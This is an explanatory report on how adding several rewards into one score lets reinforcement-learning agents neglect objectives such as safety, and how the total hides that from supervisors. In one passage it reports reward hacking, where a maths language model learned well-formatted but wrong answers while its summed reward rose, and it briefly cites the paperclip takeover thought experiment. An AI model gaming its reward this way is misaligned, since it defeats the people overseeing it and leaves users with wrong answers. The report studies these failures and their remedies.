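# How combining several rewards into one score can make AI agents neglect some objectives

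## Agents with several rewards, and what it means to neglect one

In reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model learns over many repetitions to favour actions that bring higher numerical rewards. Most of the algorithms are designed for a single reward, but most tasks have several objectives worth rewarding, such as finishing the job, avoiding harm and saving energy. Designers therefore tend to add the separate rewards together and train the agent on the total. That total can go up while the agent does badly on one objective or abandons it altogether, and a developer who watches only the total will not notice.

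### An agent that eats, drinks and collects gold

In *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (2024), Pihlakas describes a set of small simulated worlds for testing AI agents. In one of them, the agent moves around a 25-tile board for 400 steps at a time and finds food, water and gold coins. Its simulated body has readings of how much food and water it holds. Food and water are homeostatic objectives, meaning that each has a target range and the agent fails equally by having too much or too little. Gold has no upper limit. Pihlakas regards food and water as safety objectives here and gold as a performance objective. Larger systems often have the same split between performance objectives, which reward completing the task, and alignment objectives, which penalise harm or broken constraints.

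The environment records seven separate rewards for this agent. It gives positive rewards for eating, drinking and picking up gold, and penalties for too little food, too much food, too little water and too much water. Each separately recorded reward is called a reward dimension. To keep the arithmetic short, the examples below merge the seven into three, for food, drink and gold.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, it might include "walk to the nearest water when the water reading is low." The return is the total reward the agent collects by following a policy. Researchers often discount later rewards so that they count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at each of three steps gives a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 instead of 3.

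When there are three reward dimensions, the return is a list of three numbers. Suppose that training could produce any of these policies (the figures are made up):

| Policy | Food | Drink | Gold | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Gold-first | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Wasteful | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

We can reject the wasteful policy without deciding how much each objective matters, because the balanced policy matches it on gold and beats it on food and drink. Choosing between the balanced and gold-first policies is harder, because the balanced policy is better on food and drink and the gold-first policy is better on gold. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and both of these policies are Pareto-optimal. Pareto-optimality is thus a weak guarantee, because it rules out waste but still allows a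 policy under which the agent never drinks.

### From a list of numbers to one number

An agent that has to pick one policy needs some way to rank the lists. Scalarisation turns several reward dimensions into one number that the agent maximises. The commonest method is the weighted sum, also called linear aggregation, which multiplies each reward by a fixed weight and adds the results:

score = (weight × food) + (weight × drink) + (weight × gold), with a separate weight for each.

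*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) uses positive weights that add up to 1. Simply adding the rewards gives the same ranking as equal weights, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. With equal weights, the gold-first policy wins. If the designer instead chooses weights of 0.45 for food, 0.45 for drink and 0.1 for gold, the balanced policy wins with a score of 6.0, against 4.25 for the gold-first policy, although nothing else has changed.

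Designers seldom base the weights on a worked-out view of how much each objective matters. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the usual routine with a reservoir that feeds a power station. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a reward for power and a small penalty for leaving farmers short of water. The engineer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies that the tried settings produced. Doubling the weight on power, for example, need not double the power. This process also leaves the engineer to decide how much flood risk a kilowatt-hour is worth, a decision that should belong to the people around the reservoir.

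Once several rewards have been combined into one number, it is hard to tell how each one affected a decision. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that smashes a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. A single score can show only that swerving would have lowered the expected value by, say, 3.451. Separate estimates for each objective might show that swerving would almost certainly have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%. People can then debate whether the robot misjudged the risk to the dog or gave it too much weight.

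An agent neglects an objective when it could have served that objective much better but settled on a policy that leaves it below what the people who set the task would accept. In the table, the balanced policy shows that the agent could have done much better. A low score alone is not enough to establish neglect, because if the board holds no water, every policy gets a drink score of zero. Deciding what level is acceptable requires a judgement about the task that no formula supplies.

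### How an objective comes to count for little

An agent is more likely to neglect a minority objective, which is one that contributes little to the combined score because its weight or numerical scale is small or its signal is rare. Such an objective can still be important. For example, water would matter much more than gold to an animal, even if it contributed less to the score.

A small weight is the easiest cause to spot, because it appears in the formula. If food has a weight of 0.45, drink 0.05 and gold 0.5, raising the drink score from 0 to 6 adds 0.3 to the total, while one extra coin adds 0.5. An agent maximising this total will give up drinking entirely for one coin. The designer may have intended this, but 0.05 was more likely a guess.

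Differences in scale can cause the same neglect as unequal weights, but they are harder to notice. Suppose all the weights are equal, but the drink score runs from 0 to 1 while the gold score counts coins, of which there may be a hundred. Raising the drink score from 0 to 1 then adds only as much to the total as one coin. Shrinking a reward's units is mathematically the same as shrinking its weight, but units tend to be chosen by whoever wrote the measuring code, who may never have thought about priorities. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) reports this problem in training a medical language model, where some rewards are yes-or-no checks worth 0 or 1 and others are continuous scores from a learned model. Adding them directly lets the rewards with the larger range dominate and masks smaller signals that may be critical. The paper's solution is to put every reward on a common scale before adding.

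Standardising each reward separately has a drawback, because it erases their relative scale. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) also observes that reward terms often differ greatly in magnitude and that summing them raw can lead to imbalance. But to keep their relative scale, its method deliberately preserves the ratios between the terms and rescales only their total. Both choices are reasonable. A term may be large because of its units or because the designer wanted to prioritise it, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

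Rarity is a separate matter, and it survives even when weights and scales are equal. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, isolate it in a method for training language models. The method samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each response against the rest of its group, after putting every reward on a common scale within the group. A reward still teaches nothing in a group where all the responses earned the same mark. If the model earns a yes-or-no reward with probability *p*, and a group has *G* responses, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

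1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*.

With groups of eight, a reward that the model earns half the time gives a usable comparison in over 99% of groups, while one that it earns once in a hundred tries does so in under 8%. Zheng and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, every usable group adds the same fixed amount to a reward's "advantage energy", the sum of its squared learning signals over a batch. The easier reward therefore supplies about thirteen times as much energy as the harder one. Because the formula is symmetrical, a reward that the model earns 99 times in a hundred supplies as little energy as one that it earns once in a hundred. An objective can therefore have a weak signal because the agent has nearly mastered it, which is harmless as long as the behaviour holds.

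Some rewards also arrive rarely. In *PRISM*, van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with some rewards given at every step and one given only as a total at the end of an episode. They warn that the frequent rewards can overshadow the rare one and pull the agent towards short-term gains. Their method estimates a step-by-step version of the rare reward. In the most favourable comparison with training on the end-of-episode total, it more than doubled the hypervolume (a measure of how good and how varied a set of trade-offs is). Only part of that gain comes from addressing rarity, since the method also exploits the left-right symmetry of the robots' bodies and beat, by up to 32%, agents that had received every reward at every step.

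### Neglected objectives, unmeasured ones, and outvoted people

People use the word "neglect" for several different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The failure that matters most for this report is when an agent abandons an objective even though it is rewarded and recorded. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case, in which a language model trained on mathematics problems learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong. The model earned up to one point each for a correct answer, a proper format and a suitable length, and training used the plain sum. Between steps 35 and 40, the average sum rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, so the combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of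 a possible 2.

Accuracy had the same weight and scale as the other two rewards in that run, so neither put it at a disadvantage, but it was harder to earn. Yuan and colleagues explain that as wrong answers took over, fewer groups contained a correct response for training to reinforce, which further weakened the signal for accuracy. The rarity of a reward can therefore be a result of neglect as well as a cause, which makes recovery difficult. The collapse was visible in the separate accuracy score throughout.

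No such plot exists for an objective that nobody measured. If the gold-collecting agent tramples a flower bed and the designer never thought to record flowers, all three scores may still look excellent. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models this gap by assuming that a person cares about many attributes of the world, and that engineering and cognitive limits make it impractical to list them all for a robot. Neither a better rule for combining rewards nor a statistic computed from them can protect an attribute that is missing from the list.

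A "minority" may also be a group of people whose preferences lose out to those of a larger group, and the mathematics can look identical. *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, by Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, lets an objective represent either a moral system or one person's preferences. If it represents a person's preferences, balance between objectives becomes fairness between people. But a minority objective in the sense used here may be one that everybody shares, as with water, and a reward dimension that averages over many people can score well while some of them fare badly.

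### Where the concern comes from

Researchers worked on decisions with several objectives long before they applied the idea to AI safety. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues made the link early, in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). They looked at the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that others had proposed for constraining AI systems and found that each requires decisions that take account of several factors, which may conflict. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which connects this work to pluralistic alignment (serving people whose values differ), argues that designers often specify rewards wrongly, and that an agent trained on a wrong reward may behave very differently from what they wanted. Giving each aspect of alignment its own reward may make good behaviour easier to specify.

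Vamplew and Foale (2021) extended the argument beyond safety. Silver and colleagues had hypothesised that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. Vamplew and Foale replied that a model of intelligence should have several explicit rewards, and they pointed to the multi-objective nature of animal and human intelligence as support.

If the rewards are kept separate, the agent still has to choose between two policies that are each better at something, as in the table above. Smith and colleagues addressed this problem in a paper presented at a workshop in July 2021. They gave their agents one performance reward and one alignment reward, and looked for a combining rule that would raise the worst-served objective without disregarding the other. They reasoned in part that if each objective represents a moral system with some chance of being right, it is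 prudent to avoid a very bad result under any of them. They also reran each experiment with one of the two rewards multiplied or divided by 10 and by 100, to test how much each rule depends on the choice of units. Pihlakas's later worlds of food, water and gold extend this work to more objectives and add target ranges.

A related software package, levitation-opensource's *ai safety gridworlds*, logs the variance and a modified Gini index (a measure of inequality) across an agent's reward dimensions, alongside the rewards themselves. These statistics might alert a developer to an abandoned objective when the sum of the rewards does not, but this still has to be tested.

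## How a weighted sum produces neglect and conceals it

Under a weighted sum, a unit of one objective is always worth the same amount of another, no matter how much of each the agent already has. An agent nearly dying of thirst would exchange water for gold at the same rate as one that has just drunk all it needs. This fixed rate can make an agent abandon an objective even if the designer recorded every reward accurately.

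### A small advantage can attract all the effort

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort to spend at each step and two objectives, A and B. Each unit of effort earns 1.0 if the agent spends it on A and 0.9 if it spends it on B. With equal weights, three ways of dividing the effort compare as follows (the examples with objectives called A and B are all invented):

| Effort on A | Effort on B | Reward for A | Reward for B | Sum |
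|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the sum puts all its effort into A. Compared with the even split, this raises the sum by 0.5, or about 5%, and cuts the reward for B from 4.5 to zero. Economists call such an optimum a corner solution.

The obvious remedy is to give B more weight. Let *w* be the weight on A, 1 − *w* the weight on B, and *x* the effort the agent spends on A. The score is then

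*wx* + 0.9(1 − *w*)(10 − *x*) = 9(1 − *w*) + (1.9*w* − 0.9)*x*.

Each unit of effort that the agent moves from B to A changes the score by 1.9*w* − 0.9, however many units it has already moved. The agent should therefore move all ten units if this change is positive and none if it is negative. The change is zero only when *w* is 0.9/1.9, or about 0.474, so the agent abandons B at a weight of 0.48 and abandons A at 0.47. Exactly at the balance point, every division of effort earns the same score of about 4.74, so no choice of weights makes the even split the single best option.

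Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give a similar example with two actions. One is worth 0.2 on the first objective and 0.8 on the second, and the other is worth 0.8 and 0.2. An agent can mix the two actions in any proportion. With equal weights, all the mixtures tie, and with any other weights, one of the pure actions scores highest. A designer who wants a particular mixture therefore cannot choose weights that make it score higher than every alternative.

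The all-or-nothing result depends on each unit of effort on an objective adding the same amount to the score. If each further unit of effort on A added less than the one before, the agent might do best to stop partway and put the rest into B. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such gradual trade-offs. Their agent pushed a simulated particle towards a target, with one reward for arriving quickly and another for saving fuel. As they moved weight from fuel to speed, the agent generally burned more fuel and arrived sooner. Neglect appeared when all the weight was on one objective. With all of it on fuel, the best policy is never to move, and the trained agent crept forward without reaching the target. When the particle could move along two axes and all the weight was on one of them, the agent ignored both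 time and fuel on the other.

### Compromises that no weights can select

In the effort example, some choice of weights at least lets the even split tie for first place. Other compromises cannot manage even that. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on objectives A and B. All three are Pareto-optimal, because switching from any one to another loses something on at least one objective. With a weight of *w* on A and 1 − *w* on B, their scores are

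10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*).

The first and last of these always add up to 10, so the larger of them is at least 5. One of the lopsided policies therefore beats the compromise at every weight, and changing the weight will never make the agent choose (4, 4).

A better compromise, scoring (6, 6), would win outright whenever *w* is between 0.4 and 0.6. A policy scoring (5, 5) would tie with both extremes at *w* = 0.5 and lose at every other weight.

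The reason is visible on a graph where each policy is a point, with its score on A on the horizontal axis and its score on B on the vertical axis. For any given weights, all the points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. The ratio of the weights sets the line's slope, and lines farther from the origin represent higher sums. The policy with the highest weighted sum is therefore the last point the line touches as it slides outward without tilting.

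If a rubber band were stretched around the points, the sliding line could finish only on a point that the band touches. Between (10, 0) and (0, 10), the band runs straight through (5, 5) and passes outside (4, 4). If there is a policy at (6, 6), the band bends outward to touch it. The results of all the Pareto-optimal policies make up the Pareto front. Where the front bulges outward, each point has some weights that select it. Where it is straight, as in the effort example, the points along it can only tie. Where it has a dent, which researchers call a concave or non-convex region, no weights select the points inside. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, warned early on that scalarisation is fundamentally limited as a way of finding Pareto-optimal policies.

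The policy that loses out this way need not be the balanced one. In another example from Qiu and colleagues, an agent chooses among actions worth (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.65, 0.3), and a fourth that is worse than (0.65, 0.3) on both objectives. The agent picks (0.5, 0.5) if the first objective has less than half the weight, and (1, 0) if it has more. It never picks (0.65, 0.3), although that action is Pareto-optimal and at equal weights scores 0.475, close to the 0.5 that the other two score. A weighted sum can't select a policy that lies in a dent in the Pareto front, whether or not that policy is balanced.

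Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested how much this affects a learning agent. The agent steers a submarine towards one of several treasures. More distant treasures are worth more, but the agent loses a point with every step, and the ten Pareto-optimal solutions form a concave front. Shah and Jeewa trained agents with 11 different weightings, from all the weight on treasure to all the weight on time, and averaged the results over ten trials. The weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions, which were to take a treasure worth 1 after a single step or to make a long trip for the richest treasure.

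Pareto Q-learning, which keeps the rewards separate and learns many trade-offs at once, found nine of the ten solutions. But it has to store values for every situation and action, so Shah and Jeewa could not use it in their second, larger environment. There the weighted sum found more solutions than a non-linear rule that had done slightly better in the submarine task. Many of the weighted sum's solutions, though, concentrated on collecting one kind of object. How much harm a weighted sum does therefore depends on the shape of the front, which designers seldom know in advance.

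The submarine test also shows how a summary figure can hide missing compromises. The weighted sum found only the two extreme solutions and missed the other eight. Those two had a hypervolume of 778, which is 97% of the full front's 802, so someone reading only that measure would conclude that the weighted sum had achieved nearly everything possible.

Letting the agent choose randomly between policies would fill in the dents, because tossing a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives (5, 5) on average, which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the resulting shape for one class of problems as a solid with flat faces and no dents, whose corners are policies without randomness. Policies on a flat face can tie, as in the effort example. Whether a good average is enough also depends on the task.

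### Large numbers drown out small ones

Suppose a delivery robot earns one point for each of up to 100 parcels it delivers in a day, and one more point if it breaks none. A careful policy that delivers 98 parcels intact scores 99, while a hasty policy that delivers all 100 but breaks several scores 100. With equal weights, the hasty policy wins because deliveries can earn up to 100 points and avoiding breakage can earn only one, just as a drink score of 0 to 1 counted for little beside a hundred coins.

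If the designer multiplies the reward for care by 100, the careful policy wins by 198 to 100. This corrects the imbalance of scale, but a compromise in a dent still cannot win, because rescaling is equivalent to changing the weights and the proof above covers every possible weight. Rescaling can change which extreme policy wins, but (4, 4) will still lose to one of them.

A designer can also easily rescale by the wrong amount, because a reward's influence depends on how much the agent can change it rather than on its official range. If the robot will deliver 97 or 98 parcels whatever it does, the delivery reward can vary by only one point, the same as the reward for care. Multiplying the reward for care by 100 would then make it dominate. The right factor depends on which policies are available, which the designer may learn only after training.

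*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that reduces the influence of reward scale. The method finds an improved policy for each objective separately, then uses the weights to merge these policies. Under some conditions, the weights alone then control each objective's influence.

### Rare events barely move the average

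A harm with a large penalty can still have little effect on the average score if it seldom happens. Suppose a warehouse robot earns +1 for every step of useful work and −50 whenever it injures someone. Over a thousand steps with one injury, it earns 1,000 − 50 = 950 points, so its average falls only from 1.00 to 0.95 per step. A slower policy that never injures anyone but gets 6% less work done averages 0.94, which is lower. An agent that maximises the average will therefore accept one injury every thousand steps to avoid a 6% slowdown.

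A penalty lowers the average score by its size multiplied by how often the event occurs, which here is 50 × 1/1,000 = 0.05 per step. For the gentler policy to score higher, the penalty would have to exceed 60. If the faster policy caused an injury only once in 100,000 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 6,000. The original penalty suits a designer who thinks an injury is no worse than losing 50 steps of work. But a designer may well choose −50 because it looks large beside +1, without working out how many injuries it treats as acceptable.

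Rarity also weakens the learning signal, as it did in Zheng and colleagues' groups of responses. If injuries occur once per thousand steps on average, about 90% of 100-step batches contain none, and in those batches the hasty policy looks better. In *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for agents with several objectives, training on a sparse-reward objective alongside others could leave the agent unable to reach that objective's best values.

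Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for self-driving cars. For nine of them, they could compare the score of a car that stays parked with that of a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine scored the crashing car higher, because the reward for its progress before the crash was larger than the penalty for crashing.

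Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate at which a reward function scores driving and staying parked equally. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a crash earns −500 and parking earns 0. Driving scores higher than parking as long as the car completes more than five trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, that means less than one crash every 55 kilometres. The researchers found that even the strictest of the nine published functions would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. Real-world standards apply to all but one of the nine, which came from a racing video game.

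How the teams set these numbers helps explain the result. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had tuned a linear reward function by the kind of trial and error that Hayes and colleagues criticised in the reservoir example. Trial and error can reveal that a car crashes all the time, but a designer who watches a limited number of test drives may miss a risk that appears once in 10,000 trips.

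One argument for low crash penalties is that an agent crashes often when it is first learning to drive. With a severe penalty, it may correctly learn that it is better off not driving, and so never gain the experience it needs to improve. The parked car is then a corner solution too, with complete safety and no progress. Knox and colleagues reply that the designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves.

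### Two histories with the same sum

Each of these mechanisms can operate while the total goes up. The table below shows two training runs, measured at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Run 1: A | Run 1: B | Run 2: A | Run 2: B | Sum in either run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 9 | 9 | 17 | 1 | 18 |

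A supervisor who plots only the sum will see the same line for both runs, rising by 80%. In the first run, the rewards for both objectives rose by 80%. In the second, the reward for B fell by 80% and will reach zero soon after the last checkpoint if the trend continues.

The supervisor cannot recover the separate rewards from this plot. At the last checkpoint the supervisor knows only that A + B = 18, which is true of (9, 9), (17, 1) and (18, 0). Measuring more often does not help, because each new checkpoint adds one equation and two unknowns. In Pihlakas's world of food, water and gold, which has seven reward dimensions, the total leaves six of the seven numbers undetermined.

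Knowing each reward's limits narrows the range of individual scores that could have produced a given total. If A and B can each be at most 10, a sum of 18 means both are at least 8, so a total close to its maximum rules out serious neglect. A total in the middle of the range guarantees much less. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics training run, for example, format and length alone could have supplied 2 points, so the final sum of 1.973 was possible even with an accuracy of zero.

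Looking at individual steps instead of averages can also help. In a step-by-step record of the warehouse robot's combined reward, an injury would stand out as a drop to about −49 in a long row of +1s, whereas averaging over a thousand steps would hide it. This only works for harms that are large and sudden enough to recognise by their size, not for a slow decline such as the one in the second run.

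Putting all the rewards on a common scale does not solve the problem either, because a high score on one requirement can still offset a failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) point out in *RVPO* that an average can give the same score to an answer that fails one requirement badly and to one that does moderately well on all of them. They call the result "constraint neglect".

If the learning algorithm receives only the sum, then like the supervisor, it cannot tell how each objective is affected. Suppose one action gains 3 on A and loses 3 on B, while another leaves both unchanged. The algorithm receives a zero in each case, so it cannot learn that the first action harms B.

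*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated control tasks, different objectives required opposing changes to the policy in 36% to 53% of training steps. Many algorithms learn from an action's "advantage", or how much better it turned out than the agent expected. When the researchers added the objectives together before calculating the update, opposing advantages cancelled out and the combined signal lost 60% to 65% of its size.

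Some cancellation is correct in a weighted sum, since an action that gains 3 and loses 3 leaves the total unchanged. But Ambadkar and colleagues also found that an algorithm can lose useful information by adding the objectives too early. Their method calculates a separate advantage for each objective, limits how far each can shift the policy in one update, and only then applies the weights. It found better and more varied trade-offs than earlier methods, though part of the improvement may come from another feature, which pushes the agent to behave differently when the weights differ. Because the method still adds the objectives linearly in the end, it does not solve the problem of the dents.

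Keeping only the sum also makes mistakes harder to correct. Suppose the people overseeing the second run discover that B has collapsed and decide to give it more weight. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an agent that has observed only a single combined reward has no basis for adapting to such a change, whereas an agent with separate rewards can learn about each of them, even those that currently count for little. Friedman and Fontaine kept the rewards separate when training their particle-pushing agent. For each stored step, their algorithm calculated the total under several other weightings and learned from those totals as well. Users could then change the weights after training, and the agent would adjust its behaviour without retraining.

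## When a single score is enough

A single score can be enough for some tasks, despite the failures described so far. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) says weighted sums are still by far the most popular way to combine several objectives. This is partly because they are convenient, but there are also principled arguments for using a single score.

### The "Reward is enough" debate

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that an agent that maximises a single reward in a rich enough environment will acquire perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence, because it needs them to earn the reward. For example, an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects might learn to find beaches, understand the tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company that collects pebbles.

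The best evidence in "Reward is enough" comes from the board game Go. Researchers had once treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, and had struggled to combine them. The program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned all of these skills, and they worked together from the start because each had developed to help it win.

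Silver and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have several objectives, but write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solutions to special cases seldom generalise, whereas a general solution also covers them.

Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, since it is a list of rewards with one entry. A method built for lists can therefore handle a single reward, but the reverse is not true. They accept that one reward could be enough to produce knowledge, learning and imitation. But they object that a weighted sum cannot produce some compromises, and that a single number cannot represent certain priorities, such as a lexicographic ordering in which any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in performance.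 They also find the pebble collector alarming, which reminds them of a well-known thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent, told to make as many paperclips as possible, enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources.

The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues ask which abilities an agent will develop, while neglect concerns what the agent does with them. A brilliant pebble collector that cared about nothing else would confirm their hypothesis and also justify the alarm about neglect. A single score suits Go because players want territory and influence only as means to winning. A program that gives up influence and still wins has lost nothing of value. Food, water and the safety of bystanders matter for their own sake, so success at Go is weak evidence that one score will protect them.

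### Harsanyi's theorem

Economics offers a more direct argument for adding. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining the preferences of several people, and it applies equally well to several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, sets out what it assumes:

- Each objective ranks gambles by expected utility. It gives every outcome a number, called a utility, and values a gamble at the average of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities.
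- The agent's overall ranking also follows expected utility.
- If every objective is indifferent between two gambles, the agent is indifferent between them too.

It follows that the agent's utility must be a weighted sum of the separate utilities, plus a constant:

*U* = *c* + *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ.

A coin toss shows why the agent's utility must be linear in the objectives' utilities. Suppose one outcome gives objectives A and B utilities of (10, 0), another gives (0, 10) and a third gives (5, 5). Tossing a coin between the first two gives each objective an expected utility of 5, so the toss and the third outcome are equally good for both objectives. By the last assumption, the agent must be indifferent between them. Its utility for (5, 5) is therefore halfway between its utilities for (10, 0) and (0, 10), so it can't give (5, 5) extra utility for being balanced.

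Anyone who wants such a bonus has to reject one of the assumptions, most likely the last. A person might reasonably prefer a guaranteed (5, 5) to a coin toss that always leaves one objective with zero, even though the two options are equally good for each objective considered separately.

The theorem also leaves out most of what a designer needs to know, because it establishes that weights exist but not what they are. Pitis uses a version that allows negative weights, so that the overall ranking can oppose the wishes of a sociopath. A stronger assumption, that the agent must favour whatever every objective favours, would make the weights positive.

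The theorem also doesn't fix the units of utility. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of a unit are matters of convention. Multiplying all of B's utilities by 100 changes none of B's preferences, but the designer must then divide B's weight by 100 to keep the agent's ranking the same. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how a unit of A compares with a unit of B. The theorem also requires the same probabilities for every objective, and Pitis notes that it fails when people's beliefs differ.

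The utilities in the theorem may also differ from the rewards that an agent records. Suppose the utility of food and of water is the square root of the amount, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. An agent with 9 units of food and no water has a raw total of 9, while an agent with 4 units of each has a raw total of 8. But the utilities add up to 3 + 0 = 3 for the first agent and 2 + 2 = 4 for the second. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding the utilities. To use it to defend adding raw rewards, a designer would also have to show that the rewards measure utility. For gold, this would mean that ten coins for certain are exactly as good as an even chance of twenty coins or none.

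### Tossing a coin between policies

Coin tosses also protect against the problem of dents in the Pareto front. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 10) averages (5, 5), so it doesn't need the (4, 4) option that no weighted sum would select. A biased coin can produce any other average on the straight line between the two points. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) describes how such mixtures fill the gaps between ordinary policies.

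Qiu and colleagues show that if agents may act randomly, weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy. But the random mixtures all get the same score, as they did in the effort example, so maximizing the sum does not favor an even mixture over an uneven one.

A weighted sum can even help an agent pursue a fair goal if a separate procedure chooses the weights. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) aims to make the lowest average return as high as possible. It turns this into a search for the weights that minimize the best achievable weighted sum. In the example, the best achievable sum is the larger of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*). This is smallest at *w* = 0.5, where it equals 5, the average that a fair coin secures for each objective. But the right weights depend on what the environment allows, so a designer cannot simply set them in advance.

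### Averages that no single episode delivers

The coin toss has a serious flaw. Every episode (one complete run of the task) ends with either (10, 0) or (0, 10), never (5, 5). *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades off a cure against side effects. Each patient cares about their own outcome, so a good average over all patients doesn't help someone whose own outcome is bad.

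Whether the coin toss counts as neglect depends on the order in which we average and judge. Let *G* be the list of returns from one episode, E the average over many episodes, and *u* the utility function, meaning the rule that turns a list of returns into one number. There are two natural orders:

- *u*(E[*G*]) averages the returns first and then values the averages. Researchers call this the scalarised expected return.
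- E[*u*(*G*)] values each episode's returns first and then averages the values. Researchers call this the expected scalarised return.

If *u* is a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether *u* is applied before or after averaging. It does if *u* is the lower of the two returns. The coin toss is then worth 5 if the returns are averaged first and 0 if *u* is applied first, while a steady (4, 4) is worth 4 either way. The coin toss is therefore the better choice only when averaging comes first. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, in which one policy earns 50% more than another on both objectives on average, yet has a value of zero in every episode.

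*It's a matter of timescale* (2026) adds a third order, which applies *u* to the rewards at every step and then adds up the results. This suits cases where a bad combination is dangerous even for a moment. To compare all three, suppose an episode lasts ten steps, and at each step the agent can earn 1 on A, 1 on B, or 0.4 on both. If *u* is again the lower of the two numbers, four ways of behaving have these values:

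| Behaviour | Value of the average returns | Average value of each episode | Total value of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coin toss per episode | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss at every step | 5 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Alternating between A and B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.4 on both at every step | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the middle column, tossing a coin at every step does slightly worse than the steady compromise because many episodes come out uneven, at 6 to 4 or 7 to 3. Alternating does best in that column, but the agent must remember its last action. The right-hand column would be a poor choice for the agent that needs food and water, because that agent cannot eat and drink in the same step and would get no credit for taking turns.

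The choice between the first two orders depends on how people will use the policy. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) repeats the 2014 survey's advice to value the average returns if the policy will run many times and the returns accumulate, and to value each episode otherwise. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) gives investment as an example of the first case and cancer detection of the second. It also reports that most published algorithms optimise either average returns or a weighted sum. An algorithm with good published results may therefore neglect an objective in every episode.

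Valuing each episode is also harder. Many learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the immediate reward and the value of everything that follows. Hayes and colleagues explain that a non-linear utility function does not split this way. If the agent must drink at least five units, for instance, the value of one more drink depends on how many it has already had. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026) raises the same difficulty for objectives with a required minimum or a level beyond which more adds little. However, according to *FairDICE* (2025), recent theoretical work has shown that agents can feasibly optimise smooth, concave utility functions.

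### What a single reward can express

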